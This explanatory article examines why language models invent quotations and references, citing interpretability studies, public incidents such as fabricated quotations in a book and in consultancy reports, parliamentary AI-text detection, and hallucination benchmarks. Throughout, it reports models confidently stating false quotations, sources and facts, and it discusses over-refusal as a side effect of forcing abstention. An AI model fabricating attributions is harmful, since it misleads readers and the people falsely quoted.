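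A simple measure of how concentrated the model's activations were could separate famous names from invented ones before the model had written a word. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly at least 95% of the time. It separated famous names from obscure ones equally well, so it wasn't just detecting odd spellings. Brzezinka then collected 2,520 answers about the athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and the models refused twice and hedged once.

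The models also made mistakes about people they recognised. Under strict grading, the largest model gave five correct answers out of five for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. More lenient grading raised these figures to 33 and 6. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an achievement that never happened, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A model can add a false quotation to an accurate description of a speaker in the same way.

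Bielik's largest version has only 11 billion parameters, and the request for one sentence may have discouraged caveats. Other models refuse much more often. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, found that some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography. The speechwriter's result may depend heavily on which chatbot the office uses.

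Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer an explanation of why a model can carry signs that a question is unanswerable and answer anyway. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model wrote its first token, the researchers compared two of the scores from which it calculates probabilities:

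margin = z(best token for starting an answer) − z(best token for abstaining)

For one unanswerable question, the answering token's logit in a small Qwen model was 3.25 higher than the abstaining token's. At a temperature of 1, this margin makes the answering token about 26 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

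The researchers traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut unsupported answers from about 30% to 20% of the unanswerable questions, but raised needless refusals from 32% to about 42% of the answerable ones. Even a thousandfold amplification didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

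This is hard to reconcile with the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which refusal is the default and recognition switches it off. Both accounts could be right, because they concern different models and different kinds of question. A question can be unanswerable even when every name in it is familiar. The newer account also leaves one result unexplained. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components they had classed as favouring an answer, the models answered more often, so those components must do something else as well.

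Developers can train a model to refuse, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that the training transfers poorly to familiar subjects. The study separates errors based on what a model associates with the subject from other errors. Researchers trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced errors of the second kind, while leaving 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model then refused only 28% of new questions that led to association-based errors. When it was trained on 1,000 association-based errors instead, it still refused only 33%. The study concludes that these errors differ too much from one another inside the model for it to learn a general rule. A plausible but false quotation from a well-known critic is probably an association-based error.

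### How a model fills in what it only partly remembers

Once the model begins to answer, it has to generate words for the quotation. References are easier to study than quotations because anyone can check the author, title, journal and year separately. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Niimi gave the model no search tool and instructed it to leave a field empty if it was unsure, then checked all 100 references by hand.

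Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct and 17 matched no known paper. The other 68 matched a real paper but had some of the details wrong. A reader who looked up only the titles would have found most of these papers and might not have checked further.

Niimi used a paper's citation count, the number of times other works cite it, as a rough measure of how often its details appear in training text. Among the references that matched real papers, those with more citations came out more accurately. A similarity score, on which 1 means a near-perfect match, followed this line:

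similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The line predicts a score of about 0.53 for a paper with 90 citations, 0.73 for one with 900 and 0.93 for one with 9,000, or about 0.2 more for each tenfold increase. Citations accounted for 56% of the variation in the scores. For comparison, a reference with the right title but invented co-authors, journal and page numbers scored about 0.8.

Niimi also proposes two thresholds. When a paper has around 90 citations, the model starts to shift from making up plausible details to recalling real ones. Above about 1,250, it reproduces references almost word for word. The second threshold is not firm, because 1,248 is just the lowest citation count in a group of near-perfect references, and Niimi's own examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The test also covers only papers that GPT-4.1 mentioned, in one field.

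Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose, but co-authors and journals were rarely right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. This is probably because people often mention a paper by its title and first author but seldom list its co-authors outside a bibliography.

The accuracy of the year had almost nothing to do with how often a paper had been cited. Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four faulty references that Niimi compares with the real records, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. Another faulty reference from the test is dated 2022, so the model didn't always use the sample year. Repeating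 the test with a different sample year would show how often the model copied it.

Some of the false references combined pieces of real ones. In an earlier example, GPT-4.1 cited a marketing paper that doesn't exist. Some of its authors came from one real study, the start of its title from another and its journal from a third. Niimi found a similar mixture in a reference that gave the right authors for a famous paper on image generation but a title that sounded like a survey of the field.

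A model could invent a quotation in the same way, by combining the critic's usual vocabulary, another writer's argument and a sentence pattern common in opinion columns. The resemblance between Busch's quotation and Tone Schunnesson's headline would fit this explanation, though it doesn't prove it. If a work usually needs dozens or hundreds of citations before a model gets the reference right, a model is unlikely to accurately reproduce a sentence that appeared once in a regional newspaper. However, citation counts don't measure how often a text appears in the training data, so nobody can use Niimi's thresholds to calculate how many times a quotation must appear there for a model to reproduce it accurately.

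### Why the model may invent the source too

The speechwriter now asks where the critic wrote the sentence, as Busch's staff did with theirs. The model has no record of which article, if any, a phrase came from, because training changed its parameters without attaching sources to them. It continues its input, which now contains the critic's name, the quotation and a request for a source. A newspaper title followed by a date is a very likely continuation.

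A false source can be as specific as a real one. A model can generate an issue number or a count of likes as easily as it generates words, even though such details look as if they were copied from a record. The answer is more useful if the chatbot has actually run a search, because the user can then open the page it found.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues more broadly that a language model has no separate check to distinguish statements backed by evidence from those that merely fit the pattern. According to the paper, telling a model to refuse whenever it lacks evidence is unreliable because the model can misjudge what evidence it has. The argument is conceptual, and the familiarity features show that models do have some relevant information, though a model can recognise a critic's name without knowing where a sentence came from.

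Asking the model whether it is sure may not help much either. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names. Newer chatbots may do better, but a "yes" is still generated text and doesn't replace a copy of the article.

The invented sentence also becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. Earlier research found that models support a wrong answer with further false claims, some of which they reject when asked about them separately. This suggests that a model may have the correct information but stay consistent with its earlier error. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested that explanation with three assistant models and 200 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They selected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and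 then built on it.

The researchers cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well: 60.8% of the continuations contained no further error, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference small enough to be chance. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that the first mistake had forced the model into the others. When the researchers asked the original question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases.

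So in these cases the errors hardly ever displaced a correct fact that the model had learned. Sadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. The first wrong fact may have led to a particular chain of elaboration, which any replacement would break. Or some of the later errors may have been separate inventions that happened to be less likely after the new wording. The questions were very obscure, so the older explanation could still hold for facts that a model has learned.

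None of the 111 original answers included a correction. Even with the right fact in place, almost half of the continuations contained a false statement. If the speechwriter finds that the critic's quotation is invented, replacing it with a real one won't make the rest of the paragraph reliable. The model may also have invented the occasion, the critic's job title and the reaction to her remark.

### What makes an invented quotation more likely

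#### A request that assumes the quotation exists

"Give me a quotation in which she says this" presupposes that she said it, while "Has she written about this, and do you have her exact words?" allows the answer to be no. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) provides general evidence that wording affects how often models hallucinate, from tests of several prompt styles on models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. A typical model's hallucination rate under a given style differed from that model's average by about 8 percentage points. Changing the model but not the prompt made a difference of about 6 points by a similar measure. These models are now old, and the tests didn't ask for quotations.

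A second experiment by Sadi and colleagues shows how readily models can adopt a false statement from their input. They planted one false fact, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among 8 or 30 true statements and then asked about it. They compared Pythia models, which use attention as nearly all chatbots do, with Mamba models. The Mamba models were trained on the same text but combine information from different tokens in another way. With the longer texts, every Pythia model above the smallest size repeated the falsehood at least 94% of the time, compared with 29% to 76% for the comparable Mamba models. Pythia models usually repeated it even when they had answered correctly without the text.

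The prompt included worked examples that asked for answers based only on the text, so the Pythia models were arguably following instructions. They were also small pretrained models that had not been trained as assistants. A current chatbot may well object to a false premise about Australia. It has less reason to question the premise that a regional critic once complained about theatre, because that claim is plausible. The effect of such a premise on quotations is inferred from these results.

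The speechwriter's request also gives the model a name, an opinion and a format, which it only has to combine into a quotation. Because the request described what the quotation should say, the result will fit the speech suspiciously well.

#### A fixed number of quotations

Niimi limited each request to five papers partly because asking for many at once had increased the number of invented ones in preliminary tests. He gives no figures, so the evidence is weak, but there is a simple reason to expect this effect. If a critic has three well-known lines and the user demands ten, the model can repeat itself, return fewer than ten or make up the other seven. Models trained to follow instructions may be less likely to return fewer.

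A longer list would be more likely to contain a false quotation even if later quotations were no less reliable than earlier ones. If each quotation has an independent 5% chance of being false, a list of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one that is.

The format can also make a model more likely to invent details. A table with columns for speaker, date and publication has a space for each one, and GPT-4.1 filled in many of them wrongly even though it had permission to leave them out.

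#### Obscure speakers and other languages

The theory of rare facts and the evidence from references both suggest that a model is less likely to reproduce the words of people who rarely appear in its training text. Bielik's answers about obscure athletes show that a model may answer such requests instead of declining, even in the language its developers built it for. A model trained mostly on English text has probably seen even less of what a Polish athlete or a Swedish columnist has said. But Brzezinka didn't compare languages, so the last point is an inference.

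Translated quotations are harder to check. If the critic writes in Swedish and the speech is in English, even a genuine quotation has no English original, and two good translators would word it differently. A search for the English sentence may find nothing whether the quotation is real or invented, so the speechwriter needs the Swedish sentence as well.

Making models refuse whenever a name is unfamiliar would reduce invented quotations, but it would also keep them from answering questions about the people least written about. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) raises this problem and reports that a system of this kind abstains more often on obscure names. It also reports that changing a model's activations can suppress abstention as easily as induce it, so anyone who can alter the model can remove the protection.

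#### A persuasive purpose

Speeches need short, forceful sentences, and real critics often write long, qualified ones. If the draft is angry, an angry quotation becomes more probable because the draft's tone is part of the model's input. A mild answer is usable for a reporter who asks for a summary of the critic's views, but not for a speechwriter who wants a villain. This reasoning follows from how models predict text, but it isn't an experimental finding about quotations.

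The speechwriter might add "use only real quotations". This may help, but models sometimes overlook a condition when the rest of the prompt points strongly towards another answer. Hu and colleagues, whose questions about similar scientists showed a pull towards the more famous name, also tested everyday choices. In their example, a car wash is 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These questions involved practical conditions, so the comparison with quotations is only an analogy, but a model might similarly overlook the word "real" when asked for a devastating line.

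#### A long draft

A long draft contains more claims that can be false, and it may also weaken the refusal mechanism, although this is again an inference. Nguyen and colleagues measured the choice between answering and abstaining at the first token, and it predicted the rest of the reply well because each prompt contained one question. In a ten-minute speech, the first token might belong to "Ladies and gentlemen". The quotation from the critic comes hundreds of words later, in the middle of a paragraph that may already have introduced her with "As she once wrote". An apology is very unlikely at that point. The model could still paraphrase her or change the subject, but a quotation is the more natural way to continue the sentence.

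#### Search switched off

GPT-4.1 was using only its parameters when it produced 15 correct references out of 100. A chatbot that searches can copy the critic's words from the right page if it finds it. Some chatbots search automatically for some requests but not others, so the speechwriter may believe that the tool has looked something up when it hasn't. Working links are better evidence of a search than a phrase such as "according to her 2019 review".

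#### Repeated editing

An accurate quotation in a first draft may change during revision. When someone asks a chatbot to make a speech punchier, the model often writes the whole text out again, including the quotations. It can copy them exactly, but it may also reword them, because the request applies to the entire speech unless the user exempts the quotations.

Research on summaries offers indirect support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reviews work showing that summaries that reword the source are more likely to contain false content than summaries that copy its sentences. Editing a speech is a different task, so the following example and figures are only illustrations.

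Suppose the critic wrote, "Some of our subsidised theatres have lost a little of their nerve." A first edit removes "a little of", a second turns "Some of our subsidised theatres" into "Our subsidised theatres", and a third shortens the sentence to "Subsidised theatre has lost its nerve." Each change is small and arguably improves the style. Together they turn a mild complaint about some theatres into a condemnation of all of them, still in quotation marks under the critic's name.

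If each edit has a 98% chance of leaving a given quotation untouched, and the changes are independent, that quotation has about an 82% chance of remaining unchanged after ten edits. A speech with five such quotations has about a 36% chance of keeping all of them intact. An edit can also put quotation marks around a paraphrase from the previous draft, which creates a fabricated quotation without adding a word. Someone who compares each draft only with the one before it will see minor changes, so they have to compare it with the critic's original article.

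## How have invented quotations and sources reached the public?

Ebba Busch read out an invented quotation in a speech at Almedalen. Invented quotations and references have also appeared in a book, newsletters, consultants' reports and government documents. Some of these texts went through professional review before release, and in the best-documented case the editing lasted 15 months.

### A book about truth

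In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, an author and journalist for more than 30 years, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. Five days later, Ben Mullin of The New York Times asked him for the source of a quotation that the book credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days after that, the Times reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it had reviewed, in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Rosenbaum at first acknowledged "a handful", but in an October essay for Fortune, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he put the number at 26.

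The Times asked four of the people quoted about their quotations and found different kinds of error. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words attributed to her, which compared a language model to a mirror. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* did not appear in it and also got her science wrong. Meredith Broussard of New York University did say what Rosenbaum quoted, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book he cited.

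The fourth quotation was partly real. Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, had written of "a form of ideological supremacy", but he did not recognise the ending, about displacing truth "as a societal value". A checker who searched for the opening phrase would have found it and might have stopped there. McIntyre thought that, without the quotation marks, the sentence would have been an acceptable description of his work.

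The invented quotations credited to Swisher, Barrett and McIntyre all contrast what something is not with what it is, as does Busch's sentence that men's power "is not an abstraction - it is concrete". In the Swisher quotation, a model is bound not by ethics but by its training data. In the Barrett quotation, emotions "aren't just reactions to truth" but how people construct it. In the McIntyre quotation, falsehoods serve "not to misinform, but to displace truth". The contrast is common in human writing too, but it is easy to spot and is a reason to look a quotation up.

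The manuscript had many readers. Rosenbaum describes five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes to a book with over 400 citations, some of which his editors and proofreaders challenged. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote the foreword. Other prominent journalists endorsed the book, and Wired ran an excerpt. But an editor can make thousands of tracked changes without checking any quotation against its source.

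Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) asks why neither Rosenbaum nor his publisher checked the facts before publication. One reason may be that American book publishers generally leave fact-checking to their authors. The article adds that if a misquoted person sued, Rosenbaum and the publisher would be liable, not the companies that made the chatbots.

Rosenbaum's explanation has two parts. The first is that his team learned to catch the wrong kind of error. Early AI mistakes were easy to spot: web addresses that led nowhere, false DOI numbers (the permanent identifiers of academic papers) and quotations with no source. His team removed those but missed some errors that looked normal. This is believable, and it means the editing made the remaining errors harder to notice, because a reader who finds no broken links has less reason to be suspicious.

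The second part is that AI tools "fixed" quotations during editing. He had used ChatGPT and Claude, and said so in the book's acknowledgments. That could explain McIntyre's half-real quotation. Swisher's and Barrett's are harder to explain because both women rejected theirs outright, which leaves no obvious original to reword. The saved drafts could settle the matter by showing whether each quotation was right when it entered the manuscript and changed later, or was wrong from the start.

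In the essay, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the answer as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may be exactly what the chatbot produced, but a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company that made it. A reader who wants OpenAI's position would need something OpenAI published.

Because of the errors, Rosenbaum lost several events, the makers of a podcast dropped a recording with him, and the book became a joke online. He has since prepared a corrected edition. For it, he confirmed Swisher's new quotation with her by text message, a check he could have made before the first edition.

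### Summaries that turned into quotations

Peter Vandermeersch had more editorial experience than almost anyone who might have checked his work. He had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and then chief executive of the Irish division of Mediahuis, a European news publisher. Mediahuis then made him its fellow for journalism and society, a role he said included the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. He also wrote a newsletter on Substack, where authors can publish without an editor.

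In one post, he wrote about a magazine issue on the future of journalism and attributed invented quotations to eight academics, journalists and commentators. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious and contacted CJR, which had published the issue. Van den Bos also went through the rest of the newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts.

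Vandermeersch admitted that he had asked AI tools to summarise reports, trusted the summaries and worked from them, and had put words into people's mouths that he should have presented as paraphrases. OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* names the tools as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Notebook, though an AI system wrote that entry. Perplexity searches the web, and Google's notebook tool works from documents that the user supplies. If the entry is right, Vandermeersch wasn't relying only on what a model had absorbed in training, and he may have been able to check the real documents easily.

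The mistake he describes is easy to make. A writer who returns to a summary a week later can't tell from the page which words are the speaker's and which are the tool's, and a strong sentence attributed to an expert looks ready to quote. The New York Times's false quotation from Pierre Poilievre also began as an AI summary.

But paraphrasing cannot explain every quotation he published. The CJR writer, who was one of the eight, says her quotation could not have been a paraphrase because she had never said anything like it. She looked for an occasion on which she might have talked about "immersive knowledge", and Google's AI Overviews directed her to a speech by someone else that quoted her on another subject. So at least some of the quotations must have had no original, like the one that Busch attributed to Elina Pahnke and also called a paraphrase.

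Nobody had opened each report to check that the quoted words were there. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, and the OECD entry records that the articles were later removed.

### Reports by consultants and public bodies

Invented sources have also appeared in documents meant to inform policy. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited one of his colleagues with a book well outside her field. Neither Deloitte nor the government department caught the invented references before publication.

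In its corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It did not say that the model had caused the errors, so the link between the model and the false references is an inference, though a strong one. The firm repaid part of its fee.

The evidence that AI was involved is weaker for KPMG, another consulting firm. In October 2025 it published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, a report on how various organisations were using AI. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, recounts how four of them told the Financial Times that the descriptions were wrong: the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*,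 covers the same case.

The attribution to AI came from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Constantin goes further and treats it as fact that KPMG used AI to help write the report. The four denials are good evidence that the descriptions were untrue or misleading, but they can't show who or what produced them. A consultant working from an old press release could also overstate what a railway does with AI. Whatever the cause, KPMG could have asked each organisation to confirm the passage about itself. Instead, the false descriptions stayed public for about eight months.

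South Africa's government withdrew its draft national policy on AI in 2026 after readers found that it cited research that did not exist. At least 6 of its 67 sources were false. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists the draft among five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem, with 26 faulty footnotes out of 492.

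When the proportion of faulty references is this low, a reviewer can do a careful spot check, find nothing wrong and reasonably conclude that the references are sound. Someone who looked up 5 of South Africa's 67 sources at random would have had a 62% chance of missing all six false ones. Checking 10 would still have left a 36% chance. For the ENISA footnotes, a random check of 10 would have had a 58% chance of missing all 26 faulty ones.

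When nobody has admitted using AI, a reference to a work that doesn't exist is fairly good evidence of it, because people who cite carelessly usually garble a real work. A faulty footnote is weaker evidence, because links break and people mistype them. CJR mentions a British political book in which some web addresses still contained "ChatGPT". This suggests somebody followed a link from the chatbot, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot wrote the passage or that the passage is false.

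### Do politicians read what chatbots write for them?

In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a member of the legislature of New Brunswick in Canada, was speaking against a bill to create an advocate for utility customers when he read out "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section" and carried on. Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, reports that Oliver didn't notice what he had read and that nobody in the chamber reacted. People online spotted it later. The words were the chatbot's introduction to its answer, although the headline calls them the prompt.

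The chatbot's sentence was not a hallucination, because it made no false claim, and it would have been unremarkable on a screen. The incident is still useful as evidence about review. Oliver almost certainly did not read the text carefully before speaking, and a chamber full of politicians let an obviously misplaced sentence pass. They would have had even less reason to react to a plausible quotation.

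The most detailed attempt to measure how many politicians depend on AI is *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Swedish figures in the first section. It covers Swedish motions, which are proposals by members of parliament, and British written statements, but no speeches or laws. The researchers deliberately left out transcripts of speeches because these can contain spontaneous remarks that are hard to get a chatbot to imitate. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) nevertheless summarises the result as AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches.

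The British findings are also weaker evidence about individual MPs than the coverage suggests. Chalmers University of Technology calls the British texts motions, but they are written statements, which at Westminster are normally ministers' announcements of government business that officials help to draft. An AI-assisted paragraph in one may come from a government department.

#### How the detector works

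To build a detector, Suvanto and colleagues needed examples of human and AI writing on the same subjects. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before 2022 and assumed that people had written them. A Gemini model summarised each text, and then a model given only the summary wrote a new version. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the British ones used for training and testing.

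The detector then adds up evidence from single words and pairs of neighbouring words:

s = α + Σ w(i) × f(i)

Here f(i) is how often word or pair i occurs in the text, w(i) is its weight and α is a constant. A total of zero or more classifies the text as AI-written, and a negative total classifies it as human-written. Each weight starts as the difference between the item's counts in AI and human texts, divided by their sum. A word that occurred 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones would start at (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. For example, "United Kingdom" points slightly towards AI, and "UK" towards a human.

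On paragraphs not used in training, the detector was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish. The researchers then applied it to 4,209 British statements from 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish motions from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They counted a text as AI-assisted if the detector confidently flagged at least one paragraph. The AI-assisted share of British statements rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2025 and 15.5% in the first four months of 2026. When applied to whole texts, the detector classified 2.1% of the British statements from 2026 and 6.5% of the latest Swedish motions as AI-written.

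The 2021 figure measures false alarms, since ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022. If the detector kept flagging human texts at that rate, the true British share for early 2026 would be nearer 13%. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* counts 243 AI-assisted British texts out of about 4,200. The correction matters more for this total, because at the 2021 rate nearly 100 of the 243 could be false alarms. The problem almost disappears for whole texts, because the detector wrongly flagged only one in each country from before chatbots.

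The method can also miss AI-written text. When the researchers replaced a few words in an AI-written passage with synonyms, its total fell from 13.6 to 2.94. That still counts as AI, but the paragraph test ignored British paragraphs with totals between −5 and 5, so it would have missed this one. Gemini could push the total just below zero when told to make the passage sound more human. Politicians who edit their drafts thoroughly may therefore not show up in the figures, and they are presumably also more likely to catch an invented quotation.

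None of the texts disclosed AI use. The researchers searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and read every match. All the AI use in this study is therefore inferred, and a flag on a single text does not prove that the person who signed it used AI. Chalmers reports no significant differences between political parties.

#### Evidence about actual speeches

The evidence for speeches is thinner. The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had helped to compose about one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian edition of the article. This estimate is also inferred from the text. It is a share of words, so it can't be compared directly with the 15.5%, which is the share of documents with at least one flagged paragraph.

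A Labour MP told PoliticsHome that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT for correspondence and speeches. He and his staff treat the opening "I rise to speak in support of" as a sign that a chatbot was used. PoliticsHome found 601 uses of "I rise to speak" in Parliament so far that year, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same period of 2023. An election closed Parliament for several weeks in 2024, so that year is a poor baseline. The count still more than doubled from 2023, but the phrase is an old parliamentary formula, and its use doesn't show which speakers used a chatbot.

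Unnamed British officials admitted to the New Statesman (2026) that text from a language model has entered an act of parliament. They decided not to announce it. Neither their account nor the parliamentary figures include an example of an invented quotation.

### What turns an error into harm

Every case here was discovered because somebody checked, so the cases provide little evidence about inventions that nobody has noticed. Comparing them still helps explain why some errors did more damage than others.

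An invented quotation does more harm when it names a living person, because that person has to answer for it. Pahnke and the CJR writer each had to search their own work for a sentence they had never written. But a living person can also deny a quotation. Swisher, Barrett, Broussard and McIntyre all replied to the Times, but nobody could check a quotation with an anonymous DARPA researcher. Invented quotations credited to dead or anonymous people probably last longer, though they hurt fewer people directly.

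The authority of a speaker or institution gives a false statement a larger audience and can discourage questions. A reader has little reason to doubt a former editor-in-chief quoting an expert, or a large consulting firm describing its own field. Rosenbaum's endorsements may have had a similar effect, although the endorsers had not promised to verify his quotations. False statements in government documents can also affect people who never read the documents. South Africa's policy was still a draft, so the government could withdraw it before it took effect.

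Speeches have no footnotes, so Busch's audience had no reference to check, and the error came to light only because the quoted person herself exposed it. The Deloitte, South African and ENISA documents also contained mistakes, but their printed references allowed outsiders to find them. A speechwriter could get some of this benefit by publishing the script with its sources.

The evidence that deadlines are to blame is weak. The MP who spoke to PoliticsHome receives over 500 emails a week and considers AI necessary to cope. The columnist Fintan O'Toole, quoted in CJR, attributes Vandermeersch's lapse to a newspaper executive's interest in saving money, but that is a guess about his motives. Time pressure probably makes checking less likely, but Rosenbaum spent four years on his book, and the extra time didn't help because nobody used it to open the sources.

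There is much better evidence that invented quotations get through because reviewers check a text for style and not for truth. Rosenbaum's editors made thousands of changes and still missed at least 26 bad quotations. They couldn't detect the errors from the prose, which was good, and reviewers can't rely on recognising AI text either. Suvanto and colleagues cite studies in which readers correctly told AI writing from human writing only 50–55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Ars Technica had covered the risks of AI for years and had a written policy on its use, and it still published invented quotations. Knowing that models hallucinate is evidently not enough unless somebody also compares the quotations with their sources.

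Finally, an error can spread when other people copy it. Anyone who cited KPMG's account of UBS between October 2025 and June 2026 was citing a real report by a well-known firm. Someone who checked the citation would have found the claim in the report, just as Google's false claim about bees matched its source. Withdrawing the original doesn't correct the copies. Ars Technica retracted its article within two days, which left much less time for anyone to repeat the quotations.

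## How often do current models invent quotations and sources?

The public cases show that invented quotations can get past experienced editors, but not how often models produce them. On a hard test of factual knowledge with search switched off, the highest-scoring model of late 2026 answers about 12% of questions wrongly, and the most cautious models answer at most about 4% wrongly. However, the test doesn't require models to supply quotations, and "hallucination rate" can mean several things.

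### One model, four error rates

Suppose someone asks a model 100 factual questions. It answers 80 correctly and 12 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the other 8. The person then uses the 92 answers in four reports, 23 in each.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't get right | 12 / (12 + 8) | 60% |
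| Wrong answers as a share of the answers it gave | 12 / (80 + 12) | 13% |
| False claims per report | 12 / 4 | 3 |

All four figures come from the same 12 mistakes, and a headline writer could call any of the three percentages the model's hallucination rate. The 60% figure is the easiest to misread. It means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 60% of the time and admits ignorance the other 40%, not that 60% of all its answers are false.

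This rate can rise even when the model improves. If the model learned the answers to the 8 questions it had declined, it would get 88 right and still get 12 wrong, but the rate would rise from 60% to 100% because it would no longer decline any questions. The rate can also be misleadingly low for a model that knows very little. A model that answers 5 questions correctly and 4 wrongly, and declines the other 91, has a rate of about 4%, although nearly half of its answers are false.

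The most useful figure for a speechwriter who has just received an answer is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, excluding questions it declined to answer. Someone signing a report needs to know how many false claims it contains, which depends on the report's length as well as the model.

### Hard questions with search switched off

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters them so that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The models have no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly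 correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The test reports two main figures besides accuracy:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The 60% in the invented example is a hallucination rate. The net score is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that declined every question would also score zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the November 2025 paper.

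Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the earlier version, so scores from the two aren't directly comparable. In the table below, the remaining figures are calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score, and are approximate. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

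| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | first | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | first | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | first | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | first | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

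GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku declined to answer much more often and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. But it also gave far fewer correct ones. When either model did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, and users had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the current version, 67. Its hallucination rate works out to about 57%, but could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. That is more than double Haiku's rate. However, about 87% of Fable's answers are right, compared with 42% of Haiku's, and Fable was tested on the harder set of questions.

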